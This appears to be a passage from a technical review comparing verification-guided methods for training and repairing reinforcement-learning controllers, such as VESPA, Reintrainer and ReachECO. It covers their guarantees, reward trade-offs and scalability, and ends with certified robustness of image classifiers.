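To isolate the effect of the counterexamples, König and colleagues ran the same loop with p = 0. This control still verified every new tree and kept only those that passed the comparison, but all its training episodes began from the usual starting states. The return in the table is the total reward of an episode, averaged over 30 episodes per tree:

| | Before | VESPA | Control |
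|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: mean number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | At least 92.7 | At least 85.2 |
| CartPole: runs that hit the memory limit | – | 40 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| CartPole: mean return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: share of starting positions proved | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Mountain car: runs with a proof for every start | 0 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

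The CartPole property is that the cart and pole stay within the standard limits for 200 steps. The starting states span the full standard range, unlike in the 2021 experiments. No run ended with a proof for all 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory.

The counterexamples sped up progress. VESPA reached a mean of 85.1 steps after two rounds, while the control took ten. König and colleagues also compared pairs of runs that began with the same tree and random seed. After three rounds, VESPA was ahead in 26 of the 48 pairs and behind in five.

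The final difference is harder to judge. Without counterexamples, the control gained 21.4 steps from further training and the rule for keeping trees, about three quarters of VESPA's measured gain of 28.9. But VESPA ran out of memory more often, and such runs are credited only with the steps proved up to that point, so its true lead may be larger.

The number of proved steps also depends on the precision of the verifier. For 18 of the original trees, König and colleagues divided the starting states that led to the first violation into 16 parts. In 16 of 21 cases, every part then passed the step at which the undivided box had failed. Some of the gain may therefore come from trees being easier to analyse rather than safer. The experiment also left out 13 training seeds for which the verifier ran out of memory before finding a violation, so the starting figure of 63.8 steps does not describe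 SYMPOL trees in general.

VESPA's CartPole trees had longer proofs but a lower return. The mean fell from 496 to 423, but the median was still 492, so a minority of trees lost a lot. König and colleagues suggest that the return fell because training episodes ended at step 200, while the return counts up to 500 steps. The cut-off cannot explain the whole drop, since the control had the same cut-off and its mean fell only to 477. The remaining difference may be partly due to VESPA's episodes from traced-back regions, which were even shorter, and partly due to their unusual starting states.

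In the mountain car task, safety and reward both favour a quick climb. The original trees averaged a reward of 84, below the usual criterion of 90, and VESPA's final trees averaged 92. An episode lasts up to 999 steps, so a car that misses the 200-step deadline can still earn the 100 points for reaching the top. This is probably why the original trees scored 84 even though the verifier could verify them for barely half of the starting positions.

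VESPA's lead over the control is less certain here than in CartPole. Both methods reached a full proof in 42 of the 60 pairs, VESPA alone in 11 and the control alone in four. If the methods were equally good and the pairs independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. The pairs may not be independent, because they started from only six different trees. The gap was wider after two rounds, when VESPA had 36 full proofs and the control 23.

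The mountain car proofs are nevertheless unusually broad. They cover every standard starting position, from −0.6 to −0.4, which the verifier divides into 16,384 intervals. A full check takes a median of 23 seconds on a GPU. König and colleagues write that related proofs cover only 15% to 30% of the range, but they overlook the 2018 Verisig proof, which covered 95% of it for one network. In a separate test, simulation found a real failure in 98.6% of the intervals that the verifier could not prove, so over-approximation causes few of the failed proofs in this task.

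### Return and proved safety

CartPole should be a favourable case for judging safety by return, because the reward stops as soon as the cart or pole leaves its limits and so covers the safety property completely. König and colleagues tested whether a high return then implies safety. They trained 21 trees with VIPER and 32 policies with SYMPOL, and picked three of each that averaged at least 490 out of 500 points. The verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. It proved all six safe for the first ten steps, the horizon that Bastani and colleagues had considered.

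A failed proof may be a false alarm, but simulation found real failures in two of the six trees. One of these two failed from 12 of 100 million random starts. At that rate, a 1,000-episode evaluation has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including any failures, and the failures lower the average return by less than 0.0001 points. It would take about 25 million episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

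Such a risk might be acceptable for a system that runs a few thousand times, and simulating 100 million starts revealed it without any proof. The result is strongest as evidence against relying on small samples and averages. It also shows how little the usual test reveals about rare failures, since simulation at this scale found failures in 20 of the 21 VIPER trees.

On CartPole, by contrast, VESPA's retraining lengthened the safety proofs but lowered the return. A designer who kept the tree with the higher average return would often have discarded the one with the longer proof.

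### Reintrainer: shaping the reward

Yang and colleagues at Nanjing University (a different group from the one behind the 2025 method for probabilistic policies) wanted to use more of the verifier's output than a single counterexample. They object that in earlier tools that alternate training and verification, each check takes a long time but yields little information, either one counterexample or only the result that training should continue. They also criticise Trainify for requiring a special input layer and data structure. The complaint about single counterexamples doesn't fit Trainify well, because Trainify splits every box where the property fails.

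Reintrainer uses an ordinary network, without boxes, and repeats three stages. It trains the network for several rounds, checks the properties with existing verifiers such as Marabou and Verisig, and then analyses the network to decide how to change the reward.

The first quantity it measures is the gap, the distance between the required property and the strictest version that the network already satisfies. Suppose the output must be above 0 whenever the input is above 0. If the check fails, the program uses binary search to try weaker versions and may find that the output is only guaranteed to be above −5, which makes the gap 5. If further training raises the guaranteed bound to −2, the gap shrinks to 2, although a yes-or-no check would have failed both times.

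The second quantity, the density, measures how strongly each input affects the output near the edge of the region that the property describes. Reintrainer computes the densities in its interpretation stage and uses them to judge how deep inside the region a violation lies. Deeper violations reduce the reward more. For example, the mountain car property forbids a push to the left when the position is between −0.6 and −0.4 and the velocity is between 0.03 and 0.07. A forbidden push at position −0.5 reduces the reward more than one at −0.41, because a car at −0.41 is almost outside the region. A velocity of 0.07 counts as deep inside even though it is on the edge, because the car cannot go any faster and so cannot leave the region on that side.

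In one version, the program multiplies the penalty by 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), which lowers the penalty as the network gets closer to satisfying the property. The factor is 0.99 for a gap of 5, 0.88 for a gap of 2 and 0.5 for no gap. For properties that cover several steps, the program spreads the penalty over the steps before the violation. If training produces few violations but the check still fails, the program adds generated counterexamples to the training data.

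Yang and colleagues argue that these penalties leave the best policy unchanged. They rely on a theorem about reward changes of the form γψ(s′) − ψ(s), where ψ gives each state a fixed value and γ is the discount on future rewards. Such changes cancel out along a run, so they cannot make a worse policy the best. Reintrainer's penalties match this form only approximately, because they also depend on the action and include an extra term for later steps. Leaving the best policy unchanged would also be a drawback if that policy violated the property, because the penalties could not then teach the network to avoid the violation.

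### A direct comparison with Trainify

Yang and colleagues trained Reintrainer, Trainify and ordinary networks on the six tasks from the Trainify paper. These are the average rewards over 100 episodes and the results of the final verification, with Trainify in its original settings:

| Task | Property concerns | Reintrainer | Trainify | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | One action | −102, proved | −104, violated | −104, violated |
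| CartPole | One action | 500, proved | 500, violated | 500, violated |
| Pendulum | One action | −133, proved | −329, proved | −143, proved |
| B1 | Reaching the goal | −119, proved | −122, proved | −122, proved |
| B2 | Reaching the goal | −20.8, proved | −23.7, proved | −20.9, proved |
| Tora (two networks) | Staying in the safe region | −50, proved | −50, violated | −50, violated |

Reintrainer met the property in every case, while Trainify did no better in verification than ordinary training. But three of the six properties are step-wise: they constrain only a single action in a given region, not the behavior of the closed loop. The CartPole property, for instance, requires a push to the right when the cart is near the left edge and moving right while the pole tips sharply to the right. Neither Trainify nor ordinary training violated it during training, so their controllers probably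 never entered that region. A controller that fails verification of this property may still keep the pole up from every permitted start.

Enforcing properties of this kind also doesn't require retraining. A designer could add a rule that replaces the forbidden action in the given region, and the property would hold by construction.

The Reintrainer paper's results for Trainify raise further doubts. Trainify is supposed to stop training only when every property holds, so a finished controller should not fail a property it was trained for. Yang and colleagues do not explain whether they stopped it early or trained it for other properties. For Tora, Jin and colleagues had reported proofs for the same two network sizes. The Reintrainer paper prints the rates of change of B1, B2 and Tora as if they were the next states, and gives Tora's safe range as 1.5 to 1.5. If these are more than misprints,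 the two papers verified different systems. They also report different rewards for Trainify on Pendulum, −329 in the Reintrainer paper and −131 in Jin and colleagues' own experiments.

Reintrainer needed fewer simulated steps than Trainify for every network except B2, six of the seven. On Pendulum, it took 17,000 steps and Trainify took 800,000. This matters if each step takes a lot of time or effort, as on a real machine. Trainify took less computing time on the mountain car, CartPole and B2.

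A separate test on Pendulum gives little support to the interpretation stage. Over 20 repetitions, the average reward was −154 with a fixed penalty for every violation, −145 with the full method, and −147 with ordinary training. Adding the densities lowered the average from −149 to −152, and adding the gap then raised it. The standard deviation across repetitions was 7 to 11 in each case, so the test does not establish that the full method improves on ordinary training.

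### ReachECO: repairing individual boxes

Retraining can fix the policy in one box but make it worse in another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by changing the action only in selected boxes. Their tool, ReachECO, is named after engineering change orders, the small patches that chip designers apply to a finished circuit.

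*Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) introduces controllers that are trained with gradients but compile to logic circuits. The circuit compares each input with a list of thresholds, passes the resulting bits through layers of small lookup tables, counts the 1s in the output and looks up an action for that count. The thresholds divide the state space into a grid, and all states in the same box produce the same bits and therefore the same action. Kresse and Lampert report returns competitive with standard networks on five simulated robot tasks, including the high-dimensional Humanoid.

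ReachECO first runs a reachability analysis modelled on BBReach. If the next step from a box of reachable states is unsafe, ReachECO searches for other actions. The cause may lie several steps earlier, so the search goes back as many steps as necessary.

An adaptive cruise control from the paper's experiments shows how the search proceeds. The controller decides ten times per second and can change the relative speed at up to 100 m/s². The example below is calculated from these dynamics and uses single states instead of boxes. Suppose the gap to the car in front is 9 metres and shrinks at 40 m/s. The trained controller doesn't brake for two steps, so the gap falls to 5 metres and then to 1 metre.

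1. At 1 metre, the program looks for one safe step. Even full braking leads to a collision, so it goes back.
2. At 5 metres, it looks for two safe steps in a row. Full braking leaves a gap of 1.5 metres after the first, and the cars collide in the second.
3. At 9 metres, it looks for three. Full braking gives gaps of 5.5, 3 and 1.5 metres, so the search succeeds.

When the search uses boxes instead of single states, one action can lead to several successor boxes, and the program must find a safe continuation from each. The search is like a game in which the program picks an action and an opponent picks the successor box.

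A policy that is safe for three steps can still fail in the fourth. For example, braking at 60% in the first step and fully afterwards would also pass the third search, but the cars would collide in the fourth step. After every repair, the program therefore resumes the reachability analysis from the earliest step that the change affects, and starts a new search if it finds another failure.

Each successful search yields a constraint, a record of which actions are safe in which boxes along the way. Constraints from different failures may require different actions in the same grid box, but the controller can take only one. A constraint solver therefore looks for an assignment of one action to each box that satisfies all the constraints and stays close to the original controller. If none exists, the program goes back further in time for some of the failures and searches again. Finally, it compiles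 the changed actions into an extra circuit that is active only in the repaired boxes, so the output stays the same everywhere else.

Unlike Trainify, the program also checks whether merging caused a violation. It repeats the failing part of the analysis without merging, and if the violation disappears, it stops merging at that point and leaves the controller unchanged.

### What ReachECO guarantees

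Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems. The first is soundness, meaning that any controller ReachECO returns is safe from every permitted start for the stated number of steps, including between steps. As in BBReach, the guarantee has no time limit if a step adds no new states.

The second is termination. VESPA, Trainify and Reintrainer have no guarantee that their loops will end with a proof. ReachECO always stops, either with a safe controller or with the answer "unknown". This is mainly because the grid has finitely many boxes and the program considers finitely many actions, so there are finitely many controllers, and every new constraint rules out the current one. But the number of controllers is far too large to give a useful time limit. The cruise control grid has 82 × 82 = 6,724 boxes with 12 options each, so there are 12⁶⁷²⁴ possible controllers.

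The third theorem concerns completeness. If some controller on the same grid is safe, and the program's own enclosures are precise enough to prove it, ReachECO finds a safe controller. This guarantee requires the program to try every action at every point and the constraint solver to find a solution whenever one exists. Kresse and colleagues call the exhaustive search "largely aspirational", and in practice they try a short list of actions, so the theorem holds only if the list contains the actions a safe controller needs.

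### ReachECO's experiments

| Task | State variables | Controllers proved | Boxes changed | Time | Proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2 | 5 of 5 | 153 on average | 19 s on average | Unlimited time |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 3 of 3 | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15–65 min | Until docking, over 850 steps |
| Car with two obstacles | 4 | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 s | Until the goal, at most 100 steps |

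The cruise control experiment is the best test of repair, because the original controllers were plainly unsafe, crashing in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. The repaired ones crashed in none, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, since each collision had carried a 2,000-point penalty. The proofs cover about 96% of the states from which a car closing in from less than 100 metres away can still avoid a collision.

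Kresse and colleagues also repaired the same controllers by retraining them on the failures that a BBReach-style analysis found. They gave both methods, in advance, the set of states from which a collision is unavoidable. Retraining took 25 seconds and changed the output in 97% of states, while ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed it in 8%. Many of the changes from retraining may be tiny, but the average change was nine times as large as with ReachECO. Without the advance information, a method that retrained networks with a reward for keeping distance produced no controller that was collision-free in simulation.

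Knowledge of the task still helped ReachECO considerably. For starting gaps of up to 30 metres, a search over 11 actions took 163 seconds on average. Storing the regions already found to be hopeless cut this to 29 seconds, and supplying all such regions from the start cut it to 3 seconds. For gaps of up to 100 metres, the search over 11 actions was infeasible because it had to look more than ten steps ahead. The 19 seconds in the table come from a version that tries only full braking, which a designer can justify for cruise control but not for every task.

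In the docking task, a spacecraft must approach a target while staying below a speed limit that falls with the distance. No entrant in a 2025 verification competition could prove this property for every state in a smaller starting set, even over just 40 steps. One of ReachECO's three controllers passed without repair. Another had kept to the limit in only 76% of simulated runs from the starting region, and repairing it changed 3,309 of about 690 million boxes. Here too the program had outside help, from a simple backup controller that suggested the actions to try.

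The car with two obstacles is further evidence that simulation can miss problems that prevent a proof. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the analysis found a possible collision at the third step. The runs rarely visited some of the boxes that ReachECO then changed. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the collision was real but rare or an artefact of over-approximation. In either case, a designer who needs a proof has to change these boxes or compute tighter enclosures, and changing 39 of 40,000 boxes is a small modification.

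### How the three compare

| | VESPA | Reintrainer | ReachECO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Decision tree | Ordinary network | Circuit with a fixed grid |
| Response to a failed proof | Trains from traced-back states | Changes the reward | Overwrites actions in single boxes |
| Guarantee after success | Safety or reaching the goal from every permitted start | The given property, in half the tests only about one action | Safety from every permitted start, also between steps |
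| Horizon in the experiments | 200 steps for the mountain car, about 93 on average for CartPole | One action, or a number of steps that the paper does not give | Up to unlimited time |
| Certain to stop by itself | No | No | Yes, possibly without a result |

The horizons can't be used to rank the tools, because the tasks differ. The docking equations are linear, and a good controller brings all runs together at the target. CartPole is unstable, so small differences between runs grow. None of these experiments runs VESPA and ReachECO on the same task.

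ReachECO gives the strongest guarantee of the three, but it works on a fixed grid and can only choose among the actions it tries. VESPA can change the borders of its boxes as well as the actions, which suits a policy that is wrong over large regions. The two approaches could work together, since a decision tree meets ReachECO's definition of a repairable controller if its leaves use a finite set of actions. A designer could retrain a tree until few violations remain and then patch those. A single leaf may cover a large part of the state space, so the patch would first have to cut it into smaller boxes.

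## What the controllers lose in performance

A controller that has to follow a grid may earn less reward than an ordinary network and control the system less precisely near a target. The grid can also lengthen training and verification. Jin and colleagues write that Trainify provides its guarantees "without sacrificing system performance", and Tian and colleagues make the same claim for BBReach. Their experiments measured reward, and most showed little or no loss. The results are weaker evidence about precision, and in some experiments the designers refined the grid until the rewards matched.

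### Precision near a target

A system with one state variable x and a target at zero shows how constant actions limit precision. Its dynamics are

x′ = 2x + a

where a is the action. Without control, any deviation from zero doubles at every step. A controller that responds to the exact state can choose a = −2x, which brings x to zero in one step from anywhere.

Now suppose the action must be constant on boxes of width d. Two states x and y in the same box move to 2x + a and 2y + a, so the distance between them doubles whatever the action a is. The states in a box therefore spread over an interval of width 2d. At best, the action centres this interval on zero, leaving the outermost states a distance d away. Later steps cannot improve on this, because an interval of width 2d always contains at least one complete box, whose states spread over a width of 2d again. However long the controller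 runs, some states that started in the original box will be about d or more from zero.

A controller can achieve this limit with a grid line at zero, the action −d in the box to its right and +d in the box to its left. With d = 0.1, a state at 0.02 cycles forever through −0.06, −0.02, 0.06 and back to 0.02. No controller with a constant action in each box can make x converge to zero, except from isolated states that land exactly on it. For x to converge, the action near zero would have to be zero, and then any remaining deviation would double.

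Control engineers call this problem quantised feedback because the controller receives only a rounded measurement of the state. The problem is worse when deviations grow faster between decisions. If they grew by 10% per step instead of doubling, an action of −0.1d for positive x and +0.1d for negative x would eventually hold x within 0.1d of zero. Constant actions therefore lose less performance when the controller makes decisions more often.

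Boxes of different sizes also help. In a box from r to 1.5r, the action −2.5r moves every state to within 0.5r of zero, so the deviation at least halves. If each box is 1.5 times as wide as its inner neighbour, 38 boxes are enough to bring any x between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 of zero and keep it there, while a uniform grid would need 2,000. Trainify's splits and VESPA's decision trees can produce such boxes, but BBReach's grid is uniform. LinCon needs only one box here, with the law a = −2x.

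Most of the benchmark tasks would not reveal a loss of precision. The B2 controller has to reach a region 0.4 wide, and the CartPole controller only has to keep the cart and pole within their limits. Tora's controller is supposed to bring all four variables to zero, but the property Trainify proved requires only that two of them stay within ±1.5.

### What the theory of state abstraction guarantees

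The Trainify paper justifies training on boxes by citing David Abel's dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for the claim that approximate abstractions can preserve near-optimal behaviour. The dissertation's chapter on this builds on a theorem from *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017).

The theorem uses action values. The value Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount γ is a number below 1. Suppose that an abstraction merges two states only if their values differ by at most ε for every action:

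|Q(s₁, a) − Q(s₂, a)| ≤ ε

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy that is optimal for the merged problem loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy for the original problem.

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the steps of the proof give these numbers:

1. The action values in the merged problem differ from the true ones by at most ε / (1 − γ) = 1.
2. The error can make the best action look worse by 1 and another action look better by 1, so the chosen action is worth at most 2 less than the best one.
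3. The controller may lose this much at every step, and the discounted losses add up to at most 2 / (1 − γ) = 200.

The largest possible total reward is 1 / (1 − γ) = 100, so a guarantee of losing no more than 200 rules nothing out. Abel and colleagues call the bound meaningless once it reaches the maximum. At this discount, ε has to be below 0.005 for the bound to be informative, and 0.00005 or less to guarantee a loss of at most 1 point out of 100.

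A shorter argument shows that the same boxes allow a much better policy. This policy takes one state in each box and uses that state's best action throughout the box. In any other state of the box, that action is worth at most ε less than in the chosen state, while the best action is worth at most ε more. The policy therefore loses at most 2ε per step, or 2ε / (1 − γ) = 2 points out of 100 in total. So a good policy with one action per box exists if the values within each box are this close, but training is not guaranteed to find it.

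A designer can check the condition on action values only after solving the original task. Abel and colleagues also give a version that avoids this by comparing rewards and transitions. For every action, the merged states must have rewards within ε of each other and must lead to each abstract state with probabilities that differ by at most ε. But its bound grows with the number of original states. With 100 states and the same ε and γ, the bound is about two million, and it has no finite value for a continuous state space.

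The condition on transitions also fails on almost any grid over a deterministic system. If two cars in the same box move to different boxes, the first reaches its new box with probability 1, while the second reaches that box with probability 0. In the worked mountain car example, cars from a single box end up in four different boxes.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is about finite state spaces. The theory makes their approach plausible but does not bound how much performance their controllers lose.

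In practice, the loss can be far below the bound. Abel and colleagues solved five small tasks exactly, merged states whose action values differed by at most ε, and measured the value of the resulting policy, using a discount of 0.95. In Taxi, where a driver has to deliver passengers, merging states with ε up to 0.025 did not reduce the policy's value, although the bound at 0.025 equals the maximum possible value of 20. At larger ε, the value fell sharply. Abel and colleagues explain that a controller earns no reward once it can no longer distinguish the states it needs to reach the goal. In a task with random transitions and many near-optimal policies, the value declined gradually. A controller that performs well on one grid may therefore earn much less reward on a slightly coarser one, especially in tasks with a single goal, such as the mountain car.

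### The reward experiments

The experiments differ in what they compare and in how much they disclose about chance variation:

| System | Comparison | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | Same algorithm with and without a grid, four tasks | Number not given, confidence bands shown | Similar final reward, slower learning with the grid in two tasks |
| Trainify | Same algorithm with and without boxes, ten network configurations | 100 test episodes per controller, no spread given | Higher in four cases, equal in four, lower in two |
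| BBReach | Networks with and without the abstraction layer, seven tasks | Five training runs each, 95% intervals | Similar curves |
| LinCon | Linear laws and ordinary networks, eight tasks | Five training runs each, 95% intervals | Similar curves |
| VESPA, CartPole | Decision trees before and after retraining | 48 | Lower, from 496 to 423 |
| VESPA, mountain car | Decision trees before and after retraining | 60 | Higher, from 84 to 92 |

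VESPA's policies are decision trees both before and after retraining, so its figures measure the performance lost by retraining for longer proofs, not the performance lost by using boxes. The CartPole trees lost about half of the 73 points in the first round of retraining. König and colleagues accepted new trees based only on the length of their proofs, so nothing in the procedure kept the reward from falling. The standard deviation between trees also rose from 9 to 108 points.

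The final gap of 54 points between VESPA's trees and the control trees, which were retrained without counterexamples, would be about three times its standard error if all 48 runs were independent. But the trees came from only 12 original training runs, so the evidence is weaker than that. The control group also shows how much such averages can vary. König and colleagues retrained each tree in two versions, one with redundant branches removed. Both versions took the same actions at the start, but the control's final averages were 462 for the pruned trees and 492 for the unpruned ones. König and colleagues found no systematic effect of pruning.

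### How far the rewards support "no sacrifice"

Some of Trainify's comparisons could hardly have shown a benefit from exact states. In CartPole, both controllers earned the maximum reward of 500, and all the Tora networks earned identical rewards, which suggests that they reached a ceiling too. The other seven comparisons are informative, and they include the two that Trainify lost.

Both losses were on B2 and were about 12%. In the Reintrainer experiments, Trainify earned 13% less reward than ordinary training on B2. The two versions of B2 may have differed, but chance is a less likely explanation for three losses of similar size. In the same experiments, Trainify also earned less than ordinary training on Pendulum, though this conflicts with Jin and colleagues' own result. It did not earn more on any task.

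The evidence for BBReach and LinCon is better, because Tian and colleagues repeated each training run five times and published 95% intervals. Five runs are still too few to detect a small loss, since a difference between two averages has to be about 1.5 times the standard deviation between runs to be significant at the 5% level. Similar curves rule out a large loss of reward, but a loss of a few percent could go unnoticed if rewards varied by that much between runs.

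The way researchers choose the grid also makes a performance loss less likely to appear. In 2021, Jin and colleagues recommended refining the grid until the rewards matched, and Tian and colleagues required every controller in the LinCon experiments to reach a set reward. Experiments that select controllers this way show that a sufficiently fine grid can match an ordinary network on the task, but not how much performance is lost with a grid of a given width.

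The 2021 experiments varied the width of the grid cells. A coarse grid clearly lowered the reward in CartPole but hardly changed it in Pendulum, so the loss in performance depends on the task.

### Where the cost appears as time

Looking up the box for each state adds little time to training. In BBReach's seven tasks, the abstraction layer made training 7% to 81% longer, but never by more than eight seconds. Finding a suitable grid can take much longer, because the designer must train another controller for each new grid. LinCon's published training time for CartPole, 428 seconds, appears to cover only one run. If Tian and colleagues started from one box and doubled the number each time, reaching 16 boxes would have taken five runs, or about 36 minutes.

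A fine grid also slows verification. BBReach proved the required property for all 28 of its networks, while Polar proved it for 24 ordinary networks. On a single processor core, Polar was faster in seven of those 24 cases, all on B1, B2 and Tora. For one small B1 network, Polar took 3 seconds and BBReach took 43. Tian and colleagues attribute Polar's faster times to the finer grids they chose for these three tasks. When BBReach used 20 cores and Polar used one, BBReach was faster in 23 of the 24 cases.

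LinCon's times suggest that constant actions add to this verification time. For networks of the same sizes, BBReach needed about two minutes per Tora controller on one core, while LinCon needed less than two seconds. On B4, the two tools were about equally fast. The comparison is not exact, because BBReach encloses the dynamics with Ariadne and LinCon uses Flow*. But LinCon also needed far fewer boxes to reach the same reward, which reduces the work for any such tool.

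In VESPA, most of the extra effort on CartPole goes into verification. The original trees were trained for 50 million steps, and up to 11 rounds of retraining add at most 1.1 million. The median check takes three minutes on a data-centre GPU, so a run with all 11 rounds could spend over half an hour on verification. For the mountain car, the checks are much faster, but five rounds of retraining add half a million steps to the original one million.

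### The case for matching rewards

Jin and colleagues present tuning the grid as part of the method rather than a flaw in their experiments, since the method is meant to find a grid that allows both good performance and efficient verification. They also consider the extra training time worthwhile because the resulting controller can be verified. A designer who needs a proof has little use for a slightly better controller that no tool can verify. Such a designer needs only one grid that gives both an adequate reward and a proof, and the experiments show that this is often possible on small tasks.

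An average reward close to that of an ordinary network shows that little performance is lost only if the reward covers everything the designer cares about. If the task is to hold an unstable system exactly at a target, a controller with constant actions on finitely many boxes will always leave some error, even if its average reward is almost the same as the network's. Refining the grid shrinks this error but cannot remove it.

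## Whether the method works beyond small control tasks

A finer grid adds little computation when the system has one state variable, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. With ten intervals per dimension, a grid has 10² = 100 boxes for the mountain car's two variables, 10⁴ = 10,000 for CartPole's four, and 10¹², or a trillion, for a quadrotor's 12. The 2021 program processes roughly 1,000 boxes per second, so it would need ten seconds for 10,000 boxes and more than 30 years for a trillion.

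This growth affects verification much more than training. Tian and colleagues point out in the BBReach paper that the work of converting a state into its box grows only linearly with the number of variables, so a network with an abstraction layer can also learn to control a high-dimensional system. They concede that their reachability analysis may still involve exponential growth in the worst case.

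### Why only reachable boxes count

A verifier has to process only the boxes that the system can reach from its starting states. Jin and colleagues counted these boxes in their policy-extraction experiments, which assign one action to each box after training. For the mountain car, they used boxes 0.0001 wide in both dimensions, and about 25 million of these cover the whole state space. From a single starting box, the car could reach 1.2 million of them, or about 5%. A pendulum that started upright could reach only 728 boxes.

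The size of the starting region can matter more than the number of variables. For the four-car platoon, which has seven variables, Jin and colleagues started from a single box 0.01 wide in each dimension. The program found 9,721 reachable boxes and proved in 154 seconds that the cars never collide. Widening the starting region from one interval to ten in every dimension multiplies the number of starting boxes by 100 with two variables and by 10 million with seven. This growth is why the 2021 method could not finish the platoon task.

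The dynamics determine how quickly the set of reachable boxes grows from there. Suppose the closed loop multiplies the width of a set by a factor g at each step. Rounding the result out to whole boxes adds up to two box widths, so a set that is w boxes wide becomes at most gw + 2 boxes wide. For a system with four variables that starts in a single box, this gives the following upper limits after 24 steps:

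| g | Width in each dimension | Boxes at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 boxes | 256 |
| 1 | 49 boxes | 5.8 million |
| 1.1 | 187 boxes | 1.2 billion |

A controller that pulls the states together keeps the number of boxes small however long the system runs, but if deviations grow by even 10% per step, there are soon too many boxes to manage. Such growth may explain why Tora, which has no friction to damp deviations, went from one box to the limit of a million within 24 steps in the policy-extraction experiments.

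Jin and colleagues suggest that limited reachable ranges can make their method "immune to the state explosion problem". They base this on plots that follow only the central state of each box, so the plots don't show the growth caused by rounding.

In BBReach, merging keeps the number of boxes small and stable. When Tian and colleagues switched merging off, the number rose rapidly. BBReach's running time does not depend only on the number of variables. The cruise control task, with six variables, took 15 to 18 seconds on one core, while B1, with two variables but a finer grid, took 43 to 53 seconds.

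### The largest case for each tool

For each tool that uses boxes, the table lists the published case with the most state variables. It omits the 2025 method for probabilistic policies, whose abstract gives no sizes. A dash marks a detail missing from the paper's main text.

| Tool | Task | Variables | Horizon | Starting region | Complete proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method | Platoon | 7 | – | Ten intervals in each dimension | No, stopped at 10 million boxes |
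| Trainify | CartPole, Tora | 4 | n steps, with no value for n | – | Yes, for n steps |
| Policy extraction | Platoon | 7 | Unlimited | One box, 0.01 wide in each dimension | Yes |
| BBReach | Cruise control | 6 | Until the goal | – | Yes |
| LinCon | Quadrotor | 12 | 15 steps | 0.05 wide in six variables, the other six fixed | Yes |
| VESPA | CartPole | 4 | At least 93 steps on average | Full standard range | No, the target was 200 steps |
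| ReachECO | Spacecraft docking | 4 | Until docking, over 850 steps | Larger than in a 2025 competition | Yes |

None of these results combines many variables, many boxes and a wide starting region. LinCon's quadrotor has the most variables, but its grid is a single box. The platoon proof uses a seven-dimensional grid, but covers only starting states that differ by less than 0.01 in each variable. ReachECO's docking proof covers a long horizon and a fairly wide starting region, but the system has only four variables.

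### Image classifiers trained on pixel intervals

The Shanghai group has also applied the idea to image classification, where inputs have thousands of dimensions. *Boosting Verified Training for Robust Image Classifications via Abstraction* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called AbsCert. It scales each pixel value to the range from −1 to 1, divides this range into intervals of width d, and gives the network the bounds of the interval containing the pixel's value instead of the exact value.

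The goal is robustness, meaning that the classifier should give the correct label to a test image and to every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel. Rival methods, like the white-box tools for controllers, pass this whole set of images through the network layer by layer. AbsCert instead replaces the range from x − ε to x + ε around each pixel value x with the one interval that overlaps it most, then runs the network once on the resulting intervals. If the label is correct, the image counts as verified. The verified error is the share of images that fail.

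Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), among others. These are the results for the largest network they used on both:

| Images | ε | AbsCert's verified error | Best rival's verified error | AbsCert's ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.52% | 2.29% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.77% | 10.48% | 0.77% |
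| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 13.81% | 48.20% | 13.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 13.88% | 70.35% | 13.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 14.12% | 78.03% | 14.12% |

For this network, checking the MNIST test images took 0.56 seconds, compared with 337 seconds for the slowest competing method. The paper's abstract cites this 602-fold speedup. With training included, the largest speedup was 77-fold. Zhang and colleagues also trained four architectures with 11 to 138 million parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and report verified errors between 32% and 45%.

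Such sizes are possible because the label a classifier gives one image has no effect on the next image. The verifier therefore doesn't need to model dynamics or compute successor boxes, and errors don't build up over time. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even two intervals per pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, but AbsCert visits only one of them for each test image. In a control task, the verifier must follow every box the system can reach.

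AbsCert checks fewer inputs than the definition of robustness requires. Suppose one interval runs from 0 to 0.2, the next runs from 0.2 to 0.4, and ε is 0.05. A pixel with the value 0.19 has the range 0.14 to 0.24, which lies mostly in the first interval, so the program checks only that interval. An attacker may raise the pixel to 0.21. The classifier receives only the altered image, and the range around 0.21 lies mostly in the second interval, so the network gets an input that the program never checked.

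When the input has many pixels, changes of up to ε can usually move some values across an interval border. If a value is equally likely to be anywhere in its interval of width d, it lies within ε of a border with probability 2ε/d. Even if the intervals are ten times as wide as ε, this applies to one value in five, or about 600 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. The permitted changes can then lead to about 2⁶⁰⁰ different boxes. BBReach runs a separate query for every box that a set touches, which is practical with six variables but not with thousands.

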